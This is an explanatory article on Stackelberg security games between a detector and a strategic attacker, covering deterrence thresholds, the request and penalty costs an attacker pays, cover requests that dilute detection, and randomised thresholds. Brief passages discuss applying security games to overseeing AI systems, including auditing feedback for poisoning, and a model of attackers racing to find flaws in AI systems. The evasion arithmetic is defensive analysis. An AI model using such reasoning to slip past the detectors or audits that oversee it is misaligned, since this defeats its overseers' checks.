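# Stackelberg security games between a detector and an attacker who pays per request and per detection

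## The game and what each side pays

A Stackelberg security game models a conflict in which a defender moves first and an attacker observes that move before choosing the most profitable reply. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets where one firm sets its output and the others adjust to it. Most security games are about guards and the places they protect. In others, the defender chooses a detector, which is a rule, usually learned from data, that flags a request or an account as malicious or lets it pass.

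A URL reputation service tells customers whether a web address has a bad record. Someone who runs malicious sites can send it requests too, perhaps to find out which of their own addresses the security company has already caught. A detector watches the traffic and flags users who look like attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Behavior in Network Security*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, studied this problem with real data from the security company Trend Micro. The attacker in the thesis hides malicious requests among cover requests, which look benign and have no other purpose. The attacker must decide how many requests to send and how boldly to use them. Each request costs a little, and a flag costs more, since it can mean the loss of the account.

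The defender is the leader in this game. It commits to a detector, including any randomness in the detector's decisions, and the attacker can observe this commitment before moving. The attacker is the follower, and its best response is whichever action gives it the highest payoff against that detector, which may be to send nothing. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the follower needs to know only the leader's committed strategy, while the leader must know the follower's payoffs to choose its own. The defender therefore has the hard problem of estimating the attacker's payoffs.

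### When moving first pays

Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the leader gains by revealing its strategy to the follower. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two move at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can see that and plays Left, so each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the leader instead visibly commits to tossing a coin between Up and Down, Left and Right each give the follower 0.5 on average. If the follower then plays Right, the leader gets 3 or 2 with equal chance, an average of 2.5. The leader earns more because it has committed to playing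 Down half the time, which it would never do in simultaneous play. If the commitment were not binding, the leader would return to Up, and the follower, expecting this, would return to Left.

If ties go its way, a leader who can commit never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy. The leader's 2.5 in the example depends on such a tie. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best commitment on the assumption that the follower best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The pessimistic version assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. Under that assumption, the leader averages only 0.5 with the fair coin, because the follower plays Left. Playing Up 49% of the time instead makes Right strictly better for the follower and gives the leader 2.49, and playing Up 49.9% of the time gives it 2.499. The leader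 can always do slightly better by moving closer to 50%, but at 50% the tie returns, so the game has no pessimistic equilibrium. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) states the general result that a strong equilibrium, which it calls "optimistic", always exists, while a pessimistic one may not.

It is harmless to assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour when the defender can induce that choice with a small change, like the one from 50% to 49%. Game theorists call such a response inducible. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) deals with security games in which no such change exists and the strong equilibrium overstates what the defender can achieve. It proposes using the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium instead, which always exists. For a detector, the most relevant tie is between attacking and staying away.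 The defender can break it by slightly raising the detection probability, unless it already accepts as many false alarms as it can tolerate.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, it doesn't matter whether the attacker observes the detector's strategy. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) notes that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide in such games. Security games are seldom zero-sum, but Korzhyk and colleagues proved a related result for games in which the attacker strikes one target. If a defender who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, then every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

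The guarantee can fail when guards must cover targets in fixed bundles, as air marshals do when they fly out and back, though this rarely mattered in the paper's experiments. It can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once, and there the two solutions differed in a relatively large number of games. An attacker who sends thousands of requests looks more like this second sort of opponent. In the paper's example, one guard protects three targets and the attacker strikes two of them. The defender loses 11 from a strike on the first target if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. A strike on either of the others loses the defender 3 if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The attacker gains 3 from the first target unguarded and 1 guarded, and from each of the others 2 unguarded and 0 guarded. If the attacker can see the schedule, the defender posts the guard at the first target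 two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both strikes elsewhere, and loses 5 on average. In simultaneous play the attacker can't see the schedule, so posting the guard at the first target doesn't deter a strike there and reduces the loss from one by only 1. The guard therefore splits its time between the other two targets, the attacker always strikes the first target and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

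In some detector games, the defender gains nothing by committing to a strategy first. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models one in which the detector and the attacker move simultaneously, and shows that it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The equivalence holds because the defender loses exactly what the attacker nets, plus a false-alarm loss that depends only on the detector. This is a strong assumption, because it means the defender gains whatever detection costs the attacker. A banned account costs the attacker money but usually earns the defender none, and the same is true of the price of sending requests. If the defender's payoff leaves out those costs, the game is no longer equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the order of moves can matter.

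### From patrols to detectors

The idea of an inspector who announces a strategy predates machine learning. Game theorists first studied it in inspection games, such as one between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats leadership by announcement as a natural part of that theory, along with inspectees' ability to manipulate the data and inspectors' limited resources. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) adds that both sides want to avoid a false alarm, which is a reason to distrust zero-sum models of inspection.

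Security games developed around patrols. The ARMOR system scheduled road checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigned armed marshals to flights for the US Federal Air Marshals Service. The Transportation Security Administration tested a system called GUARDS, the Coast Guard adopted the method for port patrols, and researchers later applied it to poaching and illegal fishing. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, count these deployments among the most successful uses of game theory. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, put the savings to the US government at more than $100 million. Neither assessment is independent, because Milind Tambe, whose group built much of this work, is an author of both papers.

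The mathematics of a patrol is short. The defender has a limited number of guards and spreads them at random over a larger number of targets, so that each target *t* has a coverage probability *x*. An attacker who strikes *t* expects

*x* × (penalty if caught) + (1 − *x*) × (reward if not),

and the coverage probabilities cannot add up to more than the number of guards. Put the detection probability *p* in place of *x* and the same expression describes an attacker facing a detector.

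In physical security games, the defender is limited by the number of guards, since a guard at one terminal is absent from the next. Software can examine every request with little effort, so a detector is limited by false alarms instead. Flagging more malicious requests generally means flagging more benign ones, and a service can annoy only so many of its users. *Game Theoretic Optimization of Detecting Malicious Behavior*, a thesis written with the security division of the telecommunications company O2 Czech Republic, calls the ability to restrict the false alarm rate a crucial requirement in the field. Unlike an attacker choosing among fixed terminals, an attacker facing a detector can also reshape a request until it resembles a benign one. *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (2018) presents a full version of this game. The leader picks the parameters of detectors placed around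 a network, and the follower picks where to start spreading malicious content and what the content looks like. The solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium that weighs the benign traffic let through against the malicious spread.

Kim and colleagues propose applying security games to the oversight of AI systems. A defender with limited capacity would decide which human feedback to audit for poisoning, where to send reviewers before a model's release, and which model to trust with which task. The proposal is a research agenda, and its open problems include how to estimate payoffs and how to use random audits that an attacker can partly observe.

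### Thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors give each request or user a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attackers and more innocent people. The false positive rate is the share of benign requests or users that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of malicious ones. A choice of threshold fixes both together and is called an operating point. (A defender may also draw the threshold at random.)

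The Prague thesis compared detectors at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Because attackers are usually rare, even these low rates can flag more honest users than attackers. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and the detector catches 90%, 70% and 40% of the attackers at the three settings. These detection rates are invented for illustration.

| False positive rate | Attackers flagged | Benign users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
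|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |

At the 1% setting, the service would punish more than a hundred innocent customers for every attacker. Even at the strictest setting, most of the accounts it punished would be innocent. A detector with a high detection rate can therefore be useless in practice, and a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same setting.

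### The two bills

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's bill in two parts. In the notation used from here on it is

cost = (total requests × *c*) + (flagged requests × *d*).

The attacker pays the request cost *c* for every request and the detection cost *d* for each one the detector flags, so a flagged request costs *c* + *d*. Earlier research on evading detectors counted only total requests, which treats a harmless holiday photo and a blocked obscene one as costing the uploader the same. At a tenth of a cent per request and $5 per flag (again invented prices), 1,000 requests with 20 flags cost $1 for the requests and $100 for the flags. Cover requests can be worth buying because the attacker would save money by sending several thousand more requests to avoid a few flags.

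In practice, the request cost *c* covers bandwidth, processing, storage, service fees, and the delay when the service throttles a heavy user. It is often tiny. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues mention that Facebook lets a user upload 1,000 images to an album at once. The detection cost covers suspensions, bans, blacklisted network addresses, and the price of buying new accounts to get around them. Dritsoula and colleagues instead treat it as the loss of future attacks once the attacker is exposed. If a replacement account is cheap and works immediately, the attacker loses only its price, even if the old account was lucrative. If accounts are hard to replace, the lost future income is the better measure.

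The attacker weighs these costs against the gain *g*, which it earns from each malicious request that the detector misses. It is an assumption that a flag wipes out this gain. Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker keep the reward even after detection, to cover real cases such as malicious apps that make money for their owners before an app store removes them. A flag imposes *d* whenever it arrives, but it takes away *g* only if it arrives in time. The formula also applies the same *d* to every flag, which fits a service that bans at the first flag better than one that gives two warnings first.

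The defender's bill has two parts as well:

loss = (missed attacks × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm).

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) uses this split and assigns no loss to a benign request that passes. In the table's invented figures, raising the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% catches 30 more attackers and adds about 900 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed attacker does more harm than 30 false alarms. Raising it again to 1% catches another 20 attackers and adds about 9,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed attacker does more harm than 450 false alarms.

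But this sum takes the hundred attackers as given. *Configuration of Detection Software* calls this the decision-theory approach, which presumes that fraudsters do not react to how the firm sets its detector. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared it with a game-theoretic approach and found that under most circumstances firms incur lower costs with the game, because decision theory frequently over- or under-configures the detector. They also found that decision theory can do as well or better when the two approaches give similar settings, and they concede that the game requires payoff figures that are difficult to estimate. In the example, if the 0.1% setting made attacking unprofitable, the hundred attackers would leave, and the defender would pay only for the thousand false alarms. Whether a 70% chance of detection is enough to deter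 them depends on *g*, *c* and *d*.

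## How the two prices shape the attacker's best response

The simplest attacker decides only whether to send a malicious request. An attacker must also decide when to stop if a flag would close its account, and how many cover requests to send if it can send them. The request cost *c* and the detection cost *d* affect these decisions differently. All prices and probabilities in the examples are illustrative.

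### A single request

With probability 1 − *p* the detector misses the request and the attacker earns *g*. With probability *p* the detector flags it and the attacker pays *d*. The attacker pays *c* either way, so its expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *c* − *dp* = (*g* − *c*) − *p*(*g* + *d*).

A flag costs the attacker *g* + *d* because it takes away the gain and adds the penalty. The profit falls to zero when

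*p* = (*g* − *c*) / (*g* + *d*).

The deterrence threshold is the detection probability *p* at which the attacker expects to break even on a request. If the attacker gains *g* = $10 from an undetected request and pays *c* = $1 per request and *d* = $20 per detection, the threshold is (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *d*) = 9/30, or 0.30. The attacker expects to make $6 from a request if *p* is 0.10, and to lose $3 if *p* is 0.40.

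In the earlier example of a service with a hundred attackers, the strictest setting caught 40% of them. If each attacker sends one request at these prices, even that setting deters them all, and the defender pays only for its hundred or so false alarms. If an undetected request earned $100 instead of $10, the threshold would be 99/120, about 0.83, and only the loosest setting, which caught 90%, would deter them.

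At exactly 0.30 the attacker is indifferent, so a cautious defender aims a little higher.

Doubling the detection penalty *d* to $40 lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 9/50, or 0.18. Doubling the request cost *c* to $2 lowers it only to 8/30, about 0.27, but that adds just $1, compared with $20 for the penalty. Per dollar, raising *c* lowers the threshold more, since a $1 increase in *d* lowers it only to about 0.29.

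The difference grows as detection gets weaker. The table shows how high each price must be to deter the attacker if the other price does not change.

| Detection probability | Penalty that deters, with *c* = $1 | Request cost that deters, with *d* = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $20 | $1.00 |
| 0.10 | $80 | $7.00 |
| 0.01 | $890 | $9.70 |
| 0.001 | $8,990 | $9.97 |

The attacker weights the penalty *d* by the probability *p* of paying it, so at *p* = 0.01 an extra dollar of *d* costs the attacker one cent on average. As *p* approaches zero, so does the expected penalty. The attacker pays the request cost on every request, whatever the value of *p*, and that cost never has to exceed *g* to deter the attacker. A request cost of $10 therefore deters even an attacker whom the detector cannot see at all, which no penalty can do.

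The penalty column follows an old idea from the economics of crime. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) attributes to Gary Becker the conclusion that large fines with small detection probabilities are the most efficient way to deter. Raising a fine costs little and detection is expensive, so an $8,990 penalty with a one-in-a-thousand chance of detection seems a much cheaper deterrent than a $20 penalty with a three-in-ten chance. This reasoning assumes that the offender cannot change the probability of detection.

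The threshold formula also assumes that the attacker knows *p*, cares only about its average profit, and loses the gain when the detector flags the request. If the attacker instead keeps the gain when flagged, its profit is *g* − *c* − *dp* and the threshold rises to (*g* − *c*)/*d*, which is 0.45 at the original prices. If *d* is also less than *g* − *c*, even certain detection doesn't deter the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues, who let the attacker keep the gain, say that their model doesn't fit spam filtering, since nobody reads a blocked message. It fits fake news better, since the publisher has already gained readers and advertising money by the time anyone classifies the story. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) also uses this form. Its attacker collects the value of the machines it compromises, pays for each action, and loses a constant multiplied by the detector's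 confidence.

The penalty *d* can also vary by request. Dritsoula and colleagues cite tax audits, where the fine usually grows with the amount misreported. Suppose the penalty is always twice the gain. A $10 request then has the same 0.30 threshold as before, but a $100 request has a threshold of 99/300, or 0.33, compared with 0.83 under a fixed $20 penalty. A penalty that grows with the gain therefore works about as well against high-gain requests as against low-gain ones.

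### When the first flag ends the account

Below the threshold, every request is profitable on average, so an attacker with nothing else to lose would send as many as it could. Closing the attacker's account at the first flag stops this, but it changes the attacker's decision less than one might expect.

Suppose that *p* is the same for every request and that the attacker keeps what it has already earned. After each request that gets through, the attacker faces the same odds and prices as before, so if the first request was worth sending, the next one is too. The best response is therefore either to keep sending requests until the detector catches the attacker or to send none, and the threshold between the two is the same as for a single request.

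The account's value depends on how long it lasts. An attacker who continues until detected sends 1/*p* requests on average, so the account is worth the profit per request divided by *p*. That comes to $60 at *p* = 0.10 ($6 on each of ten requests), $15 at *p* = 0.20, and nothing at *p* = 0.30.

In this version, *d* covers only what the attacker loses beyond the account's future income, such as a deposit or a fine, because closing the account already takes that income away. If there is no such extra loss, *d* is zero and the threshold is 9/10. Losing the account is a weak deterrent by itself, since an attacker who stops attacking loses the same income.

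A constant *p* is unrealistic if the detector gathers more evidence with every request. Suppose instead that the chance of a flag is 1% on the first request, 2% on the second, and 0.01*n* on the *n*th. The expected profit on the *n*th request is then

$9 − $0.30*n*.

The attacker's expected net gain is $8.70 on the first request, $6 on the tenth, 30 cents on the 29th and zero on the 30th, which the attacker does not send. The attacker stops at the first request whose detection probability reaches (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *d*), where *g* is the gain from an undetected request, *c* is the price per request and *d* is the price per detection. Doubling *d* moves the stop from request 30 to request 18, and doubling *c* moves it to request 27.

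Fewer than one in a hundred accounts would survive 29 requests, and the average account would send about 12 before the detector caught it or the attacker quit. So a defender who saw only short-lived accounts could not conclude that its attackers planned to stop early.

The attacker in this example can decide whether to send another request by looking only one request ahead. Once a request is unprofitable, all later ones are worse, so accepting a loss now cannot lead to gains later. Mathematicians call such a stopping problem monotone. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves that looking one step ahead is optimal in any monotone problem with a fixed last step. The example has a last step because detection is certain by request 100. Without one, the result requires further conditions.

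An attacker that looks only one request ahead can make the wrong choice if the risk of detection falls over time. For example, suppose a service flags each of a new account's first five malicious requests with probability 0.40, then lowers the probability to 0.05. The first request loses $3 on average, so an attacker following the one-step rule would stay away. But about 8% of accounts get through the strict period, and each one that does is worth $150. This adds $11.66 to the attacker's expected profit, while the expected losses along the way are $6.92. The attacker therefore gains $4.75 on average by attacking, even though the detection probability starts well above the threshold.

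The attacker's behaviour also changes if a flag takes away his past earnings. The same chapter solves the case of a burglar who forfeits all his loot when caught. If each burglary succeeds with probability *β* and brings in *μ* on average, he should retire once his loot reaches *βμ*/(1 − *β*), which is $90 at $10 a job and a 10% risk of being caught. He stops even though the risk never rises, because he has more to lose each time. The request cost of $1 and the penalty of $20 lower the stopping point to $60, or six successful requests. A marketplace that holds back a seller's payments for some weeks can take away a fraudulent seller's past earnings in the same way, but only until the seller can withdraw the money.

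In all these cases the attacker has one account and sends requests of a fixed kind. An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts starts the count again with each one. An attacker can also vary how much it takes at a time. *Optimal Pilfering Policies for Dynamic Continuous Thieves* studies a habitual shoplifter or petrol siphoner who chooses a rate of theft. A higher rate makes arrest more likely, and arrest brings a one-off penalty and continuing punishment. The paper classifies thieves by their attitude to the gains as profit-maximisers, risk-averters or kleptomaniacs. The formulas in this section describe only the profit-maximiser.

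### Buying cover

So far the attacker has treated each request's detection probability as fixed. It can lower that probability by sending cover requests, at a price of *c* each. The Prague thesis on URL reputation trained attackers to generate such requests, but a simple formula is enough to show their value.

Suppose the attacker has one malicious request to hide. Without cover, the detector catches it with probability *q*₀. Each cover request cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion, so with *m* of them the chance is

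*q* = *q*₀ · exp(−*am*),

where *a* measures how well a cover request hides the malicious one. At *a* = 0.05, each cuts the chance of detection by about 5% of what is left. The attacker chooses *m* to minimise

*cm* + *dq*,

the cost of the cover plus the expected penalty. Here *d* stands for everything a flag would take from the attacker, including the gain.

One more cover request costs *c* and reduces the expected penalty by *adq*. Let *q*₀ be 0.8, *d* be $500 and *c* be $1. The first cover request then saves the attacker about $20. After 30 of them the next one saves about $4.50, and after 60 it saves about $1, which is what it costs. The attacker stops there. Setting *adq* equal to *c* gives

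remaining chance of detection = *c*/(*ad*),

best number of cover requests = ln(*adq*₀/*c*)/*a*.

The attacker sends about 60 cover requests, which cuts its chance of detection from 80% to 4%. The next table shows what happens when the defender doubles one of the prices.

| | Cover requests | Chance of detection | Cost of cover | Expected penalty | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = $1, *d* = $500 | 60 | 4% | $60 | $20 | $80 |
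| *d* doubled to $1,000 | 74 | 2% | $74 | $20 | $94 |
| *c* doubled to $2 | 46 | 8% | $92 | $40 | $132 |

Doubling the penalty *d* leads the attacker to send 14 more cover requests, which halve its chance of being detected and keep its expected penalty at $20. Without cover requests, the expected penalty would have risen from $400 to $800. As long as the attacker sends some cover requests, its expected penalty is *c*/*a*, which does not depend on *d*. Doubling the request cost *c* leads the attacker to send fewer cover requests and doubles its chance of being detected.

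Sanchirico described the same effect for corporate crime. A tougher sanction discourages the offence but encourages those who still commit it to spend more on concealment. In one of his examples the sanction is $1,000,000, so each percentage point of detection probability costs the offender $10,000 on average. Spending $100,000 on concealment is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by at least ten points. If the sanction doubled, five points would be enough. His argument assumes that the offender cares only about averages and uses the most effective ways of hiding first, so further spending helps less and less, as it also does in the exponential formula.

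Making concealment less effective can lead the attacker to do more of it. Suppose the defender improves the detector so that each cover request hides half as much, with *a* falling from 0.05 to 0.025. The chance of detection rises to 8% and the attacker's total cost to $132, exactly as if *c* had doubled. But the attacker now sends 92 cover requests, up from 60, because it needs more of them to get the same effect. Sanchirico warns of this case and says that to discourage concealment, the state must reduce what an extra dollar of it achieves at the level the offender has already reached. One way to do that is to use evidence that cover cannot dilute, such as a payment card that an already banned account used. If the defender could catch 30% of attackers with such evidence alone, and cover could reduce only the other 50 percentage points of detection risk, the attacker would buy about 51 cover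 requests and still face a 34% chance of detection. Its total cost would rise to about $220.

The result also requires *adq*₀ to exceed *c*, or the first cover request would not be worth buying. In the example, this means that a flag must cost more than 25 times as much as a request. Some techniques need a far higher ratio. Debenedetti and colleagues found that one group of their stealthy attacks uses so many extra requests to avoid flags that it is likely to be worthwhile only if a flag costs around 1,000 times as much as a request. For simplicity, they often set the request cost to zero. In the formula above, an attacker with free requests would buy cover without limit, and the chance of detection would go to zero.

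The exponential curve is also a convenience. Varshney and Wu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, use one for the opposite purpose, to describe how a defender's monitoring reduces the chance of missing an attack. They cite statistical theory, in which the chance of a miss often shrinks exponentially with the length of observation, but they call the curve a tractable form, not a universal empirical finding. The assumed effect of cover requests has even less theoretical support. Cover does nothing against a detector that counts only malicious-looking requests, and it makes things worse for the attacker if the detector treats heavy use as suspicious.

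The formula also assumes that the detector never flags a cover request. Suppose it flags 0.1% of them, the same rate as for the honest requests they imitate. Each cover request then has an expected cost of $1.50: the $1 price plus a 0.1% chance of a $500 penalty. The attacker sends 52 of them and faces a 6% chance of detection on the malicious request. False flags weaken the effect of a higher penalty on concealment, but they don't reverse it. Doubling the penalty also makes cover requests more expensive, but the attacker still sends more of them, about 60, and the chance of detection falls to 4%. However high the penalty, the attacker sends no more than about 74 cover requests, and the chance of detection doesn't fall below 2%.

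### Raising the penalty or the request cost

At the original prices, an attacker who buys 60 cover requests pays 60 cents more if the request cost rises by one cent. If the penalty rises by a dollar, it pays about 4 cents more on average, because it has only a 4% chance of paying the penalty. The attacker may respond by slightly changing how much cover it buys, but this makes almost no difference to its bill because it had already chosen the amount that minimises it. Sanchirico uses this argument, known as the envelope theorem, to show that a slightly higher sanction still deters some offences even though it encourages concealment. The deterrent effect is proportional to the remaining chance of detection, which concealment has made small.

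The same arithmetic determines whether the attack is worth making. Suppose $100 of the $500 is the gain from the malicious request and the other $400 is the penalty. After subtracting $1 for the request and $80 for cover and expected losses, the attacker's expected profit is $19. To eliminate that profit, the defender would have to triple the penalty to about $1,200 or raise the request cost by a third, from $1 to $1.33.

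Concealment therefore weakens the case for combining very large penalties with weak detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily optimal. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found that the highest possible fine is still efficient if offenders' concealment responds more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. Langlais also found that a more repressive policy can reduce arrests while crime rises. A service that sees fewer flags after raising its penalties therefore can't conclude from this alone that attacks have fallen. In the table above, doubling *d* halved the detections but did not stop any attacks.

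A higher penalty may even make the offence worse. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found that higher fines can lead price-fixing cartels to overcharge customers by more, because the cartels respond by hiding better, which makes a larger overcharge safer. In their model this happens only if the authorities also run a leniency programme. Whether it carries over to an attacker choosing how aggressive to make its requests depends on whether concealment protects aggressive requests as well as cautious ones.

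In two recent models, the attacker chooses how much effort to put in, and a higher price per unit of effort reduces it. In Varshney and Wu's game, the attacker picks a route through a mobile network, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The best effort is the value of the best route divided by a cost parameter, so doubling that parameter halves the effort. A fixed cost, such as the expense of developing the attack, affects whether the attacker enters but not how much effort it then puts in. For a detector, the nearest equivalent is a fee or identity check at registration. It can keep attackers out, and they can't avoid it by sending cover requests, but it doesn't change how an attacker behaves once inside.

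Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a vulnerability in an AI system. The attacker pays for each unit of search effort, and if the defender finds the flaw first, the attacker loses only that outlay. There is no penalty *d*. If the attacker finds the flaw first, it profits until the defender repairs it. With suitable units, the attacker's best effort is

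√(*Mm*) − *m*,

where *m* is now the rate at which the defender finds flaws and *M* is the rate that would deter the attacker completely. *M* grows with the value of an exploit and falls as search effort gets dearer or repairs get faster.

Let *M* be 100. If the defender's rate is 1, the attacker puts in 9 units of effort and wins 90% of the time. At a rate of 25 it puts in 25 units and wins half the time. At 64 it puts in 16 units and wins 20% of the time, and at 100 it gives up. Effort rises until the defender's rate reaches a quarter of the level that deters the attacker completely, because an attacker who still hopes to win has to work harder to keep up. A defender who improves a weak system may therefore see more attacks for a while, even though fewer succeed. Doubling the price of effort halves *M*, which at a defender's rate of 25 cuts the attacker's effort from 25 units to about 10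 and its chance of winning from 50% to 29%.

A higher penalty therefore makes attackers who stay conceal more, and a higher request cost makes them conceal less. But the defender must also consider honest users, who pay the request cost on every request and the penalty whenever the detector flags them by mistake. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest and cover requests alike, and a false flag also costs an honest user $500. An honest request then costs its sender $1.50 on average. Doubling the penalty or adding 50 cents to the request cost would raise that to $2, but the attacker's total would rise by about $52 with the higher penalty and about $24 with the higher request cost. For the same burden on honest users, the penalty hurts the attacker more because cover requests cost the same as honest ones, while the malicious request incurs the penalty far more often. The comparison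 favors the penalty more if honest users can appeal and get their accounts back, and less if they value their accounts more than the attacker values its own.

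## What the defender should commit to

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Lisý, Kessl and Pevný describe an attacker who guesses passwords on a server while a detector watches for addresses with too many login attempts. They ask where the defender should set the limit. A very low limit would flag honest users who forget their passwords. But if the attacker knows the limit is 20 attempts a minute, it makes 20 a minute and the detector never flags it.

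An attacker who knows a fixed threshold also knows which attacks the detector will miss. It picks the boldest of these and never pays the detection cost *d*, so a penalty of $1,000 deters it no more than a penalty of $10. The defender can lower the threshold to force milder attacks, but then it flags more honest users. If the defender instead draws the threshold at random and the attacker knows only the odds, every attack carries some risk and bolder attacks carry more, so the size of the penalty affects which attack the attacker chooses.

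### Mixing two thresholds

Most detectors are less predictable than a limit on login attempts, and catch some fraction of each kind of attack. Suppose a defender can choose between a lenient threshold and a tough one, with these invented rates:

| | False positive rate | Bold attacks caught | Mild attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 20% | 0% |
| Tough | 1% | 80% | 40% |

An undetected bold request earns the attacker $10 and an undetected mild one earns $3. The attacker pays $1 per request and another $10 per detection. Against the lenient threshold, a bold request makes $5 on average and a mild one $2, so the attacker sends bold requests. Against the tough threshold, a bold request loses $7 on average and a mild one $3.20, so the attacker sends none, but the defender flags 1% of benign requests.

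The tough threshold deters by more than it needs to. The deterrence threshold is 9/20, or 0.45, for the bold request and 2/13, or about 0.15, for the mild one. If the defender uses the tough threshold for a share *s* of requests, chosen at random, the detection probabilities are

bold: 0.2 + 0.6*s*,

mild: 0.4*s*.

The attacker stops profiting from the mild request when *s* reaches 0.385 and from the bold one when it reaches 0.417. Using the tough threshold about 42% of the time therefore deters both, at an average false positive rate of about 0.48%, less than half that of the tough threshold alone.

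If the attacker could send only these two kinds of request, a fixed threshold between them might do as well. But an attacker who can shape its requests freely would find a request that falls just below the threshold.

The mix depends on the detection cost:

| Detection cost *d* | Share of time on the tough threshold | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 67% | 0.70% |
| $10 | 42% | 0.48% |
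| $20 | 22% | 0.30% |

If *d* is below $2, even always using the tough threshold doesn't deter the mild attack. If *d* is $20, the defender can also choose to deter only the bold attack, which causes fewer false positives than deterring both. Using the tough threshold slightly more than 11% of the time makes the attacker prefer mild requests to bold ones, and the false positive rate is 0.20%. About 95% of the mild requests get through, so the defender must decide whether deterring them is worth raising the false positive rate to 0.30%.

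### Savings on measured detectors

In the model of Lisý and colleagues, the attacker and defender each pick a threshold. The attacker's threshold represents the boldest attack that would pass undetected at that level, and the detector catches the attack if the defender's threshold is lower. The attacker gains more from bolder attacks, incurs a fixed penalty if caught, and may choose not to attack. Making requests does not reduce the attacker's payoff. The defender loses from false alarms and from missed attacks, including those by background attackers, who never react to the detector.

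The researchers used curves of detection rate against false positive rate from a real network intrusion detector. They found the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria of the game and compared each with the best fixed threshold. Across 34 curves, committing to a random mix of thresholds cut the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20%, averaging 15%. The Nash equilibrium cut it by 0.5% to 14%, averaging 9%. Without commitment, the attacker also has to randomise among attacks, because the defender could exploit a predictable choice. A defender who commits can steer the attacker towards the mildest of those attacks.

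These savings depend on payoffs that the researchers chose, and the model doesn't cap false alarms. In one solution, the defender spends 13.5% of the time at a false positive rate just below 80%. This makes the attacker cut the strength of its attack by more than half, but a service that can tolerate only a 1% false positive rate could not use this strategy. The experiments are good evidence that randomising weakens attacks, but the savings they report are a poor guide to what such a service would save.

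The defender can benefit from mixing only a few thresholds. Two gave a substantial saving, although Lisý and colleagues prove that the exact optimum sometimes requires infinitely many. In their example, an attack of boldness *t* earns 1 + *t* if undetected and loses 1 if detected, so the detection probability that just deters it is (1 + *t*)/(2 + *t*). This is the earlier deterrence threshold with no request cost. It rises smoothly with *t*, but the detection probability from a finite mix rises in steps, so the defender flags more than necessary between them. The loss is small in practice. Lisý and colleagues estimate that about 120 well-chosen thresholds are enough to come within 5% of the optimum under conditions that their data seemed to meet.

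A standard way of improving a detector can backfire against a strategic attacker. If one operating point performs worse than a random mix of its neighbours, textbooks recommend the mix because it catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. That comparison assumes the attacks stay the same. An attacker facing the mix would switch to an attack suited to one of the neighbours, and that attack may do the defender more harm.

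Durkota (2018) describes a Stackelberg game about data theft in which a network administrator sets detection thresholds and an attacker decides how much data to take at each step. According to the survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), Durkota and colleagues found that varying the threshold at random reduced the stolen data by 30% compared with a fixed threshold. A defender can also randomise which malware detection tools to run, as in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020).

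### How much weight each threshold gets

A detector may look at dozens of features and could combine them in an enormous number of ways. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that, in their game, the defender loses nothing by using only rules that set a threshold on the reward the observed behaviour would bring an attacker. In equilibrium, more rewarding attacks are at least as likely to be detected as less rewarding ones, and the defender can produce any such pattern of detection probabilities by randomizing over thresholds.

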